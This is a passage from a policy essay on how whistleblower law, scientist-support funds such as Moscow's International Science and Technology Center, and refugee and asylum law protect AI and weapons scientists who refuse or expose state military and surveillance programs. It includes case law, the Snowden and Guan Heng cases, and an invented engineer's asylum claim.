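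SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" (text on FindLaw), which is crucial for state AI programs. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful government work can still kill people, as the atomic tests in Nevada did. An engineer who warned that one of the lawful uses covered by Google's Pentagon contract could cause thousands of deaths would probably fall outside SB 53's protection for warnings about danger, however good the evidence.

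In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends that protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

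But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company builds them, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. A general-purpose model that the military also uses remains subject to the act in its civilian uses. The act also covers most AI that the police use, banning some uses and regulating others. An engineer who reports an illegal face-recognition system therefore has much better protection if the customer is a police force than if it is an intelligence service, even if the software is the same.

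The United States has no equivalent federal law, but in May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or their own managers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the bill would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They consider this limit sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand trade secrets to competitors.

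The bill would do more than SB 53 for people who work on military contracts, because it lets employees report dangers to national security and has no exemption for lawful government activity. If an engineer at a contractor learned that a targeting model regularly mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, the engineer could tell a senator, and the company could not lawfully fire them for it.

That changes if the test results are classified. The U.S. Senate text has no clause on classified work and protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Giving secret files to someone without the right clearance is usually a crime, so the engineer would need a recipient whom another law allows to see them. The bill also appears not to cover government employees, because it defines an employer as a person or entity "engaged in commerce". Intelligence officials would still have to use separate procedures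 for reporting to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. An older statute already protects employees of Pentagon contractors when they tell those overseers about lawbreaking or serious danger, but it excludes most intelligence contracts.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A bipartisan draft in the House would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Depending on its final wording, it could suspend California's protections before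 Congress provides any of its own.

None of these laws gives much protection to a scientist who quietly refuses. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but the federal bill has no such clause. Even that clause would not have covered Alex Turner or Liguori, who objected to military work that their employer and the Pentagon considered lawful. Under the federal bill, a company could not punish an engineer for warning a manager that a project is dangerous, but it could still fire the engineer for then declining to work on it.

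### What happens to whistleblowers, and what compensation can repair

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to 30 whistleblowers in cases from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each case in interviews, news reports and academic articles.

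Beri and Baker estimate that 17 to 20 of the 30 (57 to 67 percent) suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal. Four people (13 percent) are known to have received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and improved those of at least 17 percent. At least 87 percent acted partly for moral reasons, and at least 43 percent worried about retaliation before they reported.

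Government bodies accounted for 43 percent of the cases in the sample, and intelligence was the most common field, at 20 percent. None of the cases is recent enough to involve the Pentagon's new AI contracts. Only four people are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Manning gave secret American military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, and Winner sent a secret American intelligence report to *The Intercept*.

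An AI researcher can't use these figures to estimate their own risk of retaliation, because nearly three-quarters of the cases were American and all of the whistleblowers were well known and got their information out. Studying only well-known cases could bias the retaliation rate in either direction. Retaliation makes a better news story, which would raise the rate, but whistleblowers silenced early never become famous, which would lower it.

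The sample is also very small. Even if it were representative, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true retaliation rate from about 39 to 73 percent, and four death threats with a rate from about 5 to 30 percent. Beri and Baker studied only people who reported something, so their data don't cover those who refused and kept quiet.

Retaliation can be hard to prove even when a law forbids it. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The federal bill would address this problem by using the burden of proof from an aviation safety law. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then have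 to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

A right to sue still helps only people who are able to wait. Under the bill, an employee would complain first to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. That may be too long for a foreign engineer whose right to live in the United States depends on the job. Ganz and Koch would let such workers stay temporarily while they pursue a well-founded claim. Beri and Baker would go further and offer informant visas to whistleblowers in other countries.

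Equity also complicates compensation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that puts median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The federal bill would award employees double their lost pay but does not mention equity. If a court counted only cash, an engineer who lost a year's pay would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000, which is close to the total loss. The doubling, which should deter the company, would then do little more than replace the lost equity. Courts might well include equity, but an engineer deciding whether to report could not be sure of that.

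Some help is available before any lawsuit begins. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit run by Karl Koch, offers defense grants and connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free. It also lets insiders question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Advice at this stage may be worth more than a larger payment later, because it reaches people while they are still deciding what to do. A scientist considering refusal could ask the same lawyers whether a contract or security clearance would cause problems.

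Beri and Baker also recommend cash rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. According to Bullock and Arnold, it has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. Such rewards would work badly for state AI programs, because a government is unlikely to fine its own defense ministry for a program it ordered, and without a fine there is no money to share. They would not help scientists who only refuse to take part, because refusing produces no information to reward.

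### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research

The largest attempt to give weapons scientists another income began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when many of them lost some or all of their pay. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In November 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began operating in 1994.

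Teams of scientists proposed civilian research projects, often with a foreign partner. The host government had to approve each proposal before the foreign governments decided which to fund. The center paid wages directly to the scientists so that their institutes could not take a share, and the wages were free of local tax. Over the next two decades it supported tens of thousands of people, and a sister center in Kyiv ran a similar program.

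*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber (*International Security*, 2005), examined whether Western money changed scientists' intentions. In a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, about 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing to consider it, but Russian grants made no such difference.

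The contrast between Western and Russian grants suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better scientists winning more money. But researchers who already liked working with Western colleagues may have been more likely to apply for Western grants. Telling an interviewer that you would consider a job in North Korea is also very different from taking one. The survey is decent evidence that the grants reduced temptation, but weaker evidence that they stopped anyone from leaving.

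*Saving Soviet Science* (2017), by the economist Ina Ganguli, made a cleaner comparison using a different program. The financier George Soros funded emergency grants of about $500 for more than 28,000 scientists. To qualify, they needed a certain number of papers in leading journals, so Ganguli could compare scientists just above the cutoff with those just below it, who were otherwise much alike. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science, and the effects were long-lasting.

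Such a small sum made a large difference only because Russian salaries had collapsed. An offer of $500 won't keep an AI engineer out of a military laboratory. But Ganguli's result suggests that support can save a scientist's career if it arrives when they would otherwise have to give up research. A fund that took a year to approve each applicant would be too late.

Neither study shows that money helped anyone refuse to work for their own government. Scientists could take the Moscow center's grants and remain on the staff of a weapons institute. In 2001 the US Congress's audit office found that the State Department did not monitor what the scientists did when they weren't working on the funded projects. In 2007 the same office found that more than half of the scientists it sampled from a related Energy Department program had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some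 institutes were using that program to recruit younger staff.

Those findings raise a problem for copying the model for AI. A grant to a government laboratory could subsidize the program a scientist wants to leave. Paying only people who have already left would avoid this, but it would lose the Moscow center's main advantage, which was that scientists could accept help without openly breaking with their employer.

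The United States tried a much smaller version in Iraq. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion, the State Department announced a program to find civilian work for Iraqi weapons scientists, with an initial budget of about $2 million. A center in Baghdad paid stipends and was supposed to connect the scientists with reconstruction projects. But the violence made ordinary work difficult, and association with the Americans was dangerous. American forces were also holding several senior weapons scientists in detention, which probably discouraged others from coming forward.

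### When the state still wants the scientist

Russia could barely pay its weapons scientists in the early 1990s, and Saddam Hussein's government no longer existed when the American program in Iraq began. No functioning state was fighting to keep these scientists at work in either case. The Moscow center even helped the Russian government, because foreign taxpayers were paying to keep valuable experts in the country.

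That arrangement became less attractive to Russia as its finances recovered. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the country's withdrawal from the center, which left Moscow in 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan. The foreign donors could not carry on without the Russian government, which had to approve projects, exempt the payments from tax and let foreign auditors into its institutes.

Unlike Soviet physicists in 1992, AI researchers have governments and companies competing to hire them. A government short of AI engineers has no reason to let a foreign fund pay them to leave a military project. It may also treat the payment as evidence of a crime, as Iran did with Kokabee's student loans, so a scientist who refuses to take part could be in more danger with a monthly transfer from a Western foundation than without one.

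In countries where people can resign freely, a fund does not need the government's consent. A foundation could offer DeepMind employees a year's income if they left over military work, and neither Google nor the Pentagon could stop it. At $150,000 a person, supporting 100 people for a year would cost $15 million. Many would still take a large pay cut, but the purpose would be to make leaving bearable, and Turner left without any such offer. The fund would probably also have to provide computing power, since few individuals can afford enough to continue serious AI research.

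A government might still cancel research contracts with a university that hired these people, or describe the fund as foreign interference in national defense. The fund would also be of limited use to someone facing prosecution for exposing classified work.

A program on the Moscow model might become possible again if governments agreed to limit some kinds of military AI. A state closing a laboratory would need new jobs for its staff, and foreign money for civilian work could make the agreement easier to accept. Until then, a scientist whose government is expanding its program and punishes people for leaving it will find little protection at home and may have to seek it abroad.

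## How refugee law treats those who refuse or expose

Courts have applied the 1951 Refugee Convention to many people who reported official corruption and to some soldiers who refused to take part in war crimes. The Convention was not written with weapons scientists or software engineers in mind, so a scientist has to argue by analogy with one of those groups. The argument is usually stronger for a scientist who exposed a program than for one who quietly refused to work on it.

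*Legitimizing resistance*, Khoday's 2013 doctoral thesis at McGill University, examines how courts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States treated asylum seekers who had resisted oppression. Three kinds of people had won refugee status: those who took up arms against authoritarian governments, soldiers who deserted because they objected to particular military actions, and people who challenged corruption or economic oppression. Khoday counts both refusing wrongful orders and calling attention to wrongdoing as resistance, and adds that people whom a state orders to carry out oppression are also oppressed, since they will probably suffer if they refuse. An engineer on a detention program fits that description fairly well, although Khoday has no category for scientists.

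### The tests a claim has to pass

An applicant must be outside the home country, as Omid Kokabee was in Texas and Mordechai Vanunu was in London. Most governments also require people to apply on their territory or at their border. Someone whose danger arises after leaving home can apply as a refugee *sur place*. An example is a scientist who learns of an arrest warrant while at a conference abroad.

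The applicant must also have a well-founded fear, meaning a genuine fear supported by objective evidence. The harm doesn't have to be more likely than not. The US Supreme Court suggested in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance could be enough, and British and Canadian courts also accept less than an even chance. Kokabee would have struggled to show even that much risk before his arrest.

The harm has to be serious enough to count as persecution. Torture and long arbitrary detention qualify, but losing a job or a research grant rarely does. Recent American decisions have set a high threshold. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025* (2026) lists rulings by the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that hears appeals from immigration judges. The Board held in one case that death threats alone rarely amount to persecution, and in another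 that three days in detention and one beating without significant injury did not. Since March 2026, federal appeals courts have had to defer to the immigration authorities on whether harm amounts to persecution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Must Defer to Immigration Judges on Asylum, Justices Say*. An applicant who loses at the first hearing therefore has less chance of winning later.

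Ordinary prosecution isn't persecution, because otherwise every fugitive could claim asylum. It can become persecution if the law is unjust, the trial is unfair or the sentence is out of proportion to the offense.

The persecution must also be linked to one of the Convention's five grounds, which for a scientist will usually be political opinion. In *Nexus to civil or political status*, a chapter of their textbook on refugee law, James Hathaway and Michelle Foster defend this requirement as a regrettable but principled way to ration asylum. They explain that applicants need not hold the opinion, as long as the persecutor believes they do. This helps scientists who think of themselves as apolitical. An engineer who refuses a military project for purely personal reasons can claim persecution for an imputed political opinion if the security service treats the refusal as disloyalty.

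Finally, an applicant who passes all these tests can still lose protection under the exclusion clause because of past conduct. This is a particular risk for people who worked on a program before turning against it.

### When exposing wrongdoing is a political opinion

Dionesio Grava was a customs police officer in the Philippines who three times exposed smuggling by his supervisors. After the third time, he testified against the local collector of customs, who had ordered him not to. Someone then slashed his tires, poisoned his dog and his monkey, and mailed him a shirt with a black ribbon, signifying a death threat. He fled to the United States, where the Board of Immigration Appeals treated these acts as personal retaliation.

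The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, disagreed in *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000). It held that whistleblowing against a supervisor isn't always political, but that exposing corrupt officials can be, even if the whistleblower has no political theory. The question was whether Grava had acted against a governing institution or only against individuals whose corruption was an aberration. The court sent the case back to the Board to decide whether his fear was well founded.

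A state AI program fits this reasoning easily. Objecting to a surveillance system that a ministry ordered means objecting to government policy, which is more obviously political than catching a smuggler. The link is harder to prove when a private company retaliates. In a later Ninth Circuit case, whose text is on FindLaw, a Mongolian man accused a drinks company of corruption after it fired him. He had to show that his opinion was at least one central reason for the persecution and that the government was unable or unwilling to control it, and he lost. An engineer at a defense contractor would need evidence connecting the company's retaliation to the state.

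American courts disagree about whether complaining internally is enough. Isidro Perez-Ramirez worked for a forestry agency in Mexico, where he reported fictitious employees on the payroll to his supervisor. He later refused to arrange corrupt purchases. Police arrested him eight times and tortured him. The Board of Immigration Appeals rejected his claim because he had not gone to an outside agency, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Perez-Ramirez v. Holder* (2011) that telling a supervisor was sufficient.

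The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had set a narrower test in *Haxhiu v. Mukasey* (2008). Whistleblowers there must go outside their official duties and the chain of command and seek a political result by exposing corruption publicly. The applicant, an Albanian official, met the test because he had gone to the press after the government fired him. Attackers then beat his son and tried to kidnap his daughter.

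The Ninth Circuit's approach is better suited to secret programs. Under the Seventh Circuit's test, a scientist expresses a political opinion by giving a warning to a newspaper but not by sending the same warning to the minister. That rewards people for publishing secrets when a confidential report might have been enough. It also conflicts with laws such as California's SB 53, which doesn't protect employees who go to the press.

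*Perez-Ramirez* is also useful to scientists who refuse, because the court treated his refusal to take part in corruption as political activity in itself. But in 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim of a woman whose employer had harmed her for refusing to falsely say she had embezzled funds, because it saw the dispute as a private matter. In 2020 the same court confirmed that being mistaken for a whistleblower can also count as an imputed political opinion. A scientist who resigned quietly just before someone else leaked the program's files might rely on that rule.

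Canadian law is more generous. In *Ward* (1993) the Supreme Court of Canada defined political opinion as any opinion on a matter in which "the machinery of state, government, and policy may be engaged". An armed republican group in Northern Ireland had ordered Patrick Ward, one of its members, to guard hostages. When he learned that the group planned to kill them, he let them escape, and it tortured him and sentenced him to death. The court accepted that his act could itself convey a political opinion, although he had never made a speech or published anything. In *Klinko* (2000) Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that the definition covered a Ukrainian businessman's formal complaint about widespread corruption, even though Ukraine's government officially opposed corruption too.

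Ward's case may be the closest refugee law comes to protecting a scientist who simply refuses, since he was an insider who would not go along with what his organization was about to do. But he did more than resign, because he also freed the hostages.

### Why state secrets are harder

Someone who leaks state secrets can usually prove a political opinion but may have trouble proving persecution. A government that prosecutes someone for publishing classified files is enforcing the kind of law that nearly every country has, including the one considering the asylum claim, whereas an official who has a whistleblower beaten for exposing a smuggling racket is breaking the country's own law. The government can also say, sometimes truthfully, that it would have prosecuted the leaker whatever the leaker's opinions were.

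In *When Should Whistle-Blowers Be Entitled to Asylum* (2013), the American law professor Michael Dorf argues that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn would clearly have been a refugee if the Soviet Union had charged him with revealing state secrets in his books about its labor camps. Dorf argues that this would be true even if Soviet leaders had cared only about secrecy. On this view, prosecuting someone for revealing gross human rights abuses is almost automatically persecution.

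The comparison is persuasive when the secret is the abuse itself. It is less persuasive when someone takes a large collection of files that includes legitimate secrets, because the government can base its case on those. A scientist who copies only the documents that prove the abuse therefore has a better asylum claim than one who copies the whole server.

### Edward Snowden's search for asylum

Edward Snowden left a contractor's job in Hawaii in May 2013 and flew to Hong Kong with files from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government. *The Guardian* soon reported that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The Justice Department charged him with theft and two offenses under the Espionage Act, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. On June 23 he flew to Moscow, apparently on his way to Latin America. The United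 States had revoked his passport, and he spent more than five weeks in the airport's transit zone.

Snowden requested asylum from about 20 countries. Several, including Norway and Austria, replied that he would have to apply from their territory. Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua were willing to take him, but he had no safe way to get there. In July several European countries refused to let the Bolivian president's plane through their airspace on its way home from Moscow, apparently because of a rumor that Snowden was aboard. On August 1, Russia gave Snowden temporary asylum for one year.

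In The Federal Lawyer (2013), the immigration lawyer Alicia Triche applied the tests for refugee status to Edward Snowden's case. She had little doubt that he had expressed a political opinion. The difficulty was showing that the United States was prosecuting him because of it, or that the penalty would be so disproportionate or otherwise unjust as to amount to persecution. Geoff Gilbert, a professor who edited the *International Journal of Refugee Law*, thought Snowden was clearly fleeing prosecution and had no right to asylum. The US attorney general had promised Russia that Snowden would not face torture or the death penalty.

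Snowden's supporters had good arguments too. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defense, so a jury could not lawfully have acquitted him on that basis. Chelsea Manning received a 35-year sentence in August 2013, after pretrial solitary confinement that a UN expert on torture called cruel, inhuman and degrading. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the mass collection of phone records went beyond what Congress had authorized, which strengthened Snowden's claim that he had exposed wrongdoing. But the House intelligence committee said in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy.

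On the facts of his case, most refugee tribunals would probably have turned Edward Snowden down, though many might reasonably have disagreed with that result if he had revealed only the phone-records program. No independent court ever decided whether he was a refugee. Russia's decision to grant him temporary asylum settles little, because that status is a humanitarian permit that doesn't require a finding that someone is a refugee.

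On October 29, 2015, the European Parliament voted 285 to 281 to call on EU countries to drop any charges against Snowden, protect him and prevent his extradition. It described him as a whistleblower and an international human rights defender. The resolution was not binding, since national authorities decide asylum claims, and no EU country took him in.

Russia replaced Snowden's temporary asylum with a three-year residence permit in 2014, extended it in 2017 and granted him permanent residence in 2020. President Vladimir Putin made him a citizen in September 2022. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, so in law Snowden is safer from extradition than many recognized refugees, though he depends on a government that could make his life there impossible.

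Scientists from other democracies would face similar resistance. In *Hinzman* (2007), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that two American soldiers who had deserted over the Iraq war should first have made proper use of the protections available at home. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Board of Immigration Appeals told American immigration judges in 2026 that they should generally deny asylum to people from highly developed democracies that respect human rights, with exceptions involving national security or foreign policy. A British engineer who leaked details of a military AI system probably could not get asylum in the United States unless the American government wanted to grant it.

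### Guan Heng's footage from Xinjiang

Guan Heng, a Chinese citizen, had a much easier legal case than Snowden but still spent more than five months in detention. In 2020 he traveled to Xinjiang and secretly filmed sites where China was holding Uyghurs and other minorities. He left China in July 2021 because he did not dare publish the footage there, according to Michigan Public (2025). He flew to Ecuador and then the Bahamas, posted most of the video on YouTube, and crossed to Florida in a small inflatable boat that October. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Whistleblower who exposed Uyghur camps granted asylum* (2026) describes the footage as crucial evidence for journalists reporting on the camps.

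Immigration officers detained him in August 2025, and the government planned to deport him to Uganda. It dropped that plan in December after public protests. At his hearing on January 28, 2026, he was asked whether he had made the video to get asylum. He said he had acted out of sympathy for the Uyghurs. Judge Charles Ouslander believed him and granted asylum, noting that Chinese police had questioned his family, Newsday reported. Police had visited his father three times after the video appeared.

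The authorities released Guan on February 3. The next day, the government had not told the Associated Press (2026) whether it would appeal, which it had 30 days from the ruling to do. Guan's claim succeeded when American immigration judges were approving only about a tenth of claims.

Guan's evidence was unusually strong. NextShark's *Chinese whistleblower granted asylum after exposing Xinjiang abuses* reports that the judge cited the State Department's finding of genocide against the Uyghurs and a department letter about Guan's work. A scientist who exposes a program that the US government has not condemned would have no such finding to rely on. Guan had also never worked for the Chinese state, so he had no secrecy agreement to break and nobody could accuse him of helping to build the camps.

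### Soldiers who refuse to commit war crimes

For scientists who refuse, the most promising cases are those of soldiers who refuse to serve. States may generally conscript people and punish those who don't serve. But paragraph 171 of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) handbook for asylum officials makes an exception when the international community has condemned the type of military action as contrary to basic rules of human conduct. Punishment for refusing to take part can then be persecution in itself. Disagreeing with the government about whether a war is justified is not enough.

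The European Union turned a version of this exception into law. Its Qualification Directive, which set the criteria for refugee status, listed punishment for refusing military service in a conflict as a form of persecution if that service would involve war crimes or other acts covered by the exclusion clause. The regulation that replaced the directive in mid-2026 keeps the rule.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in *Shepherd* (2015). Andre Shepherd, an American army mechanic who had maintained helicopters in Iraq, deserted from his base in Germany in 2007 after being ordered back to Iraq, and later applied for asylum in Germany. The court held that the rule can cover support staff as well as those who fight. A mechanic can qualify if his work is reasonably likely to give indispensable support to war crimes. The crimes need not have happened yet if the applicant can show that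 they are highly likely.

The court also set conditions that made Shepherd's claim difficult. Refusing to serve had to be the only way to avoid taking part, so a soldier who could have applied for conscientious objector status but did not would normally lose. National courts had to consider whether the UN Security Council had authorized the operation and whether the army prosecuted its own war criminals. A court in Munich rejected his claim in 2016.

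In *EZ* (2020) the same court was more generous to a Syrian who had fled conscription during the civil war. Syria offered no lawful way to refuse service, and its army was committing war crimes so systematically that any conscript was likely to contribute to them. The court said there was a strong presumption that refusing to serve in these conditions was connected to a protected ground such as political opinion. Syrian authorities would probably see a refusal as opposition, whatever the conscript's real reasons.

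American law has moved the other way. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit repeated an older rule that forcing someone to take part in "inhuman conduct" may be persecution. But in July, in *Matter of R-A-N-* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals overturned a grant of asylum to a Russian who feared being sent to fight. The Board said he needed to show that the army would necessarily require him personally to commit inhuman acts, and that this was linked to a protected ground. International condemnation of Russia's army was not enough. In June the Fifth Circuit (2026) had described a similar case in which the immigration judge found that a sentence of up to two years for evading Russian conscription was not disproportionate.

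### Whether the rule reaches a civilian engineer

The EU rule refers to "military service", so a civilian employee falls outside its wording. But the directive's list of forms of persecution is not exhaustive, and a lawyer could argue that punishing a civilian for refusing to help commit war crimes is just as bad as punishing a soldier for it. After *Shepherd*, an engineer's distance from the battlefield should not be decisive. Someone who maintains a targeting model that selects civilians for attack may give more indispensable support to a war crime than a helicopter mechanic does.

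The requirement that refusal be the only way to avoid the work would defeat many claims. Alex Turner could resign from Google DeepMind, so he did not need refugee status to avoid military work. The argument for protection applies much better to engineers in a country that stops them from resigning or imprisons those who do.

Surveillance programs often operate in peacetime, when they cannot involve war crimes, but they may still contribute to crimes against humanity, which do not require a war. The UN human rights office said in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs might amount to such crimes. An engineer who refused to build software for choosing the detainees could therefore make a serious argument under the EU rule's logic, if not its exact words. That argument would not extend to refusing work on ordinary telephone tapping.

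Canada may be more open to such claims. In *Key* (2008), a Federal Court judge considered the case of an American soldier who had taken part in night raids on Iraqi homes. The judge held that officially condoned military misconduct well short of a war crime could support a refugee claim, and sent the case back for a new decision. Humiliating home searches resemble abusive surveillance more than battlefield killings do. But no leading case in any of these countries extends the soldiers' rule to a civilian scientist, and a tribunal could easily decline to do so.

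### Exclusion for earlier work on the program

Article 1F of the Refugee Convention excludes people if there are "serious reasons for considering" that they have committed war crimes, crimes against humanity, serious non-political crimes before reaching the country of refuge, or acts contrary to the purposes of the United Nations. No conviction is necessary. If a scientist spent years on a program before fleeing, the evidence they give of the danger may therefore also be grounds for excluding them. For example, an engineer who gives convincing evidence that a system sent innocent people to camps will face more questions about who built it.

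Working for a government that commits crimes is not enough to exclude someone from refugee protection. Rachidi Ezokola, a diplomat from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, resigned in 2008 and sought refuge in Canada, where officials first excluded him because of his government's crimes. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected guilt by association and ruled that exclusion requires a voluntary, knowing and significant contribution to the crime or criminal purpose. Relevant facts include a person's rank and duties, how long they stayed after learning of the crimes, and whether they could have left. Under this test, the chief designer at a weapons laboratory could be excluded, but a cleaner there would not be.

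A person who acted under duress can often avoid exclusion. Under UNHCR's guidelines, officials should consider duress, which the statute of the International Criminal Court defines strictly. There must be a threat of death or serious bodily harm, the person must act reasonably to avoid it, and they must not intend to cause greater harm than they are escaping. A scientist who stayed in a program under threat of losing their job would not qualify, and one threatened with prison but not physical abuse probably would not either, even if they had a good moral excuse for staying.

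The United States makes no exception for duress when it denies asylum to anyone who "assisted, or otherwise participated in" persecuting others. Daniel Negusie refused to fight for Eritrea against Ethiopia. Eritrea imprisoned him and later forced him to work as a prison guard. The attorney general's 2025 order in *Matter of Negusie* reinstated a ruling that coercion makes no difference. Once evidence suggests an applicant may have taken part in persecution, the applicant has to prove otherwise.

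In *Matter of D-G-B-L-* in January 2026, the Board took the same view of serious non-political crimes and declined to follow UNHCR's guidance on duress. Sawicz (2025) argues in *Thus Conscience Does Make Cowards of Us All* that Congress did intend an exception for people forced to persecute others. The American rule is especially unhelpful for exposing state programs because it turns away some of the people who know most about them. Michael Levi has proposed lifting exclusion for weapons scientists who come forward.

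The leak itself is less likely to lead to exclusion. American authorities weigh the seriousness of a crime against its political character, and extradition law has traditionally treated treason and espionage as purely political offenses. A host government can still refuse protection to a refugee who endangers its own security.

The UN Convention against Torture forbids governments from sending anyone back to torture, whatever the person has done, so it protects even people excluded from refugee status. In the United States, applicants have to show that torture is more likely than not, and those who succeed get little beyond protection from return to the country where they would face it. Negusie won this protection even though he could not get asylum.

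### An invented claim

Suppose a government employs an engineer to build a face-recognition system for ordinary policing. Her managers then tell her to adapt it to identify members of a religious minority, which they say will help find missing people. After two months of this work, she learns that the police are using the system to send people to detention camps. She continues for another month, then refuses to do any more. The laboratory fires her and the police question her twice. She flies abroad and applies for refugee status.

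Six months later, with her claim still pending, she publishes the system's manuals and a list of 3,000 detainees. Her government charges her with revealing state secrets, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and arrests her brother.

| Test | After she refuses | After she leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the country | Met | Met |
| Well-founded fear | Doubtful: two interviews and no charge | Strong: a criminal charge and her brother's arrest |
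| Persecution | Weak unless others who refused went to prison | Likely, given the sentence and what she revealed |
| Political opinion | Arguable, and easier in Canada than in the United States | Strong |
| Exclusion | At risk for her last month on the project | The same risk, with little added by the leak |

Her first claim depends mostly on what happened to other people. If she could show that the police had imprisoned 4 of 30 colleagues who refused, that would suggest a risk of about 13 percent. This is above the one-in-ten chance that the US Supreme Court thought could be enough, though judges don't decide cases by arithmetic alone. She would still need to show that the state treats refusal as opposition. In Canada she could cite *Ward*. In the EU she could argue from *EZ*, though she was never a conscript. In the United States she could cite *Perez-Ramirez* if a court in the Ninth Circuit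 heard her case, but the government would answer with *R-A-N-*.

The second claim is much stronger. Her government might insist it was only enforcing its secrecy law, but the secret was the persecution itself, as in Dorf's Solzhenitsyn example. An official might suspect her of leaking to improve a weak claim, as the question put to Guan suggests. Her earlier refusal would help answer that suspicion, because it shows she objected before she had anything to gain. If she had also published the locations of military radar stations, the government could plausibly say it was punishing her for that.

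Exclusion could still defeat both claims. In Canada, the first two months should not count against her, because she didn't know what the system was for. The last month is a serious problem, and the outcome would depend on how much she contributed and whether she could have left sooner. If guards had threatened to torture her, duress might excuse her work that month. Duress would not excuse it in the United States, and an immigration judge who found that she had assisted in persecution would have to deny her asylum, even though the leak put her in danger. She could then stay only if she proved that she would more likely than not face torture at home. If she had refused on the day she learned about the camps, she would have had a good argument against exclusion in either country.

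## Refuge offered in exchange for information on weapons programs

A government that finds a foreign scientist useful can admit that person under its own immigration powers, without having to ask whether the scientist fears persecution on one of the Refugee Convention's grounds. It can also attach conditions, and the main one is usually that the scientist provide information.

An offer of refuge in exchange for information can protect people whom refugee law excludes. Years of work on a weapons program count against an applicant under the exclusion clause, but they are usually the reason for such an offer, because senior staff know more about the program. However, nobody has a right to be admitted this way, and scientists who have no information to give cannot benefit.

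### The Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act

The United States came close to writing this bargain into law before the Iraq war. Senator Joseph Biden sponsored a bill to admit Iraqis with "the courage to betray Saddam's nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs", as he put it in The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*. The *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* would have created a new temporary visa that could lead to permanent residence. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

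1. The person had at some point worked on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, or on missiles or other ways of delivering them.
2. The person had "critical and reliable information" about such a program.
3. The person had given that information to the US government or was willing to.
4. The person had also given it to international inspectors, or might be willing to.
5. Giving the information had put the person in danger or would do so.
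6. Admitting the person would serve the public interest or national security.

The first condition is broad enough to cover a technician who left years earlier. The fifth is narrow because it required the danger to come from informing, so an Iraqi whom the regime had threatened for refusing to build weapons would not have met it.

The bill capped admissions at 500 in total, not counting relatives. About 18,000 scientists, engineers and technicians had worked on Iraq's weapons, and American officials believed some 500 of them might have significant information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*.

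The bill's family provision covered spouses, parents, and sons and daughters of any age, married or not, and the attorney general could add other relatives. But officials had to approve each relative separately, and nothing in the bill helped anyone get out of Iraq.

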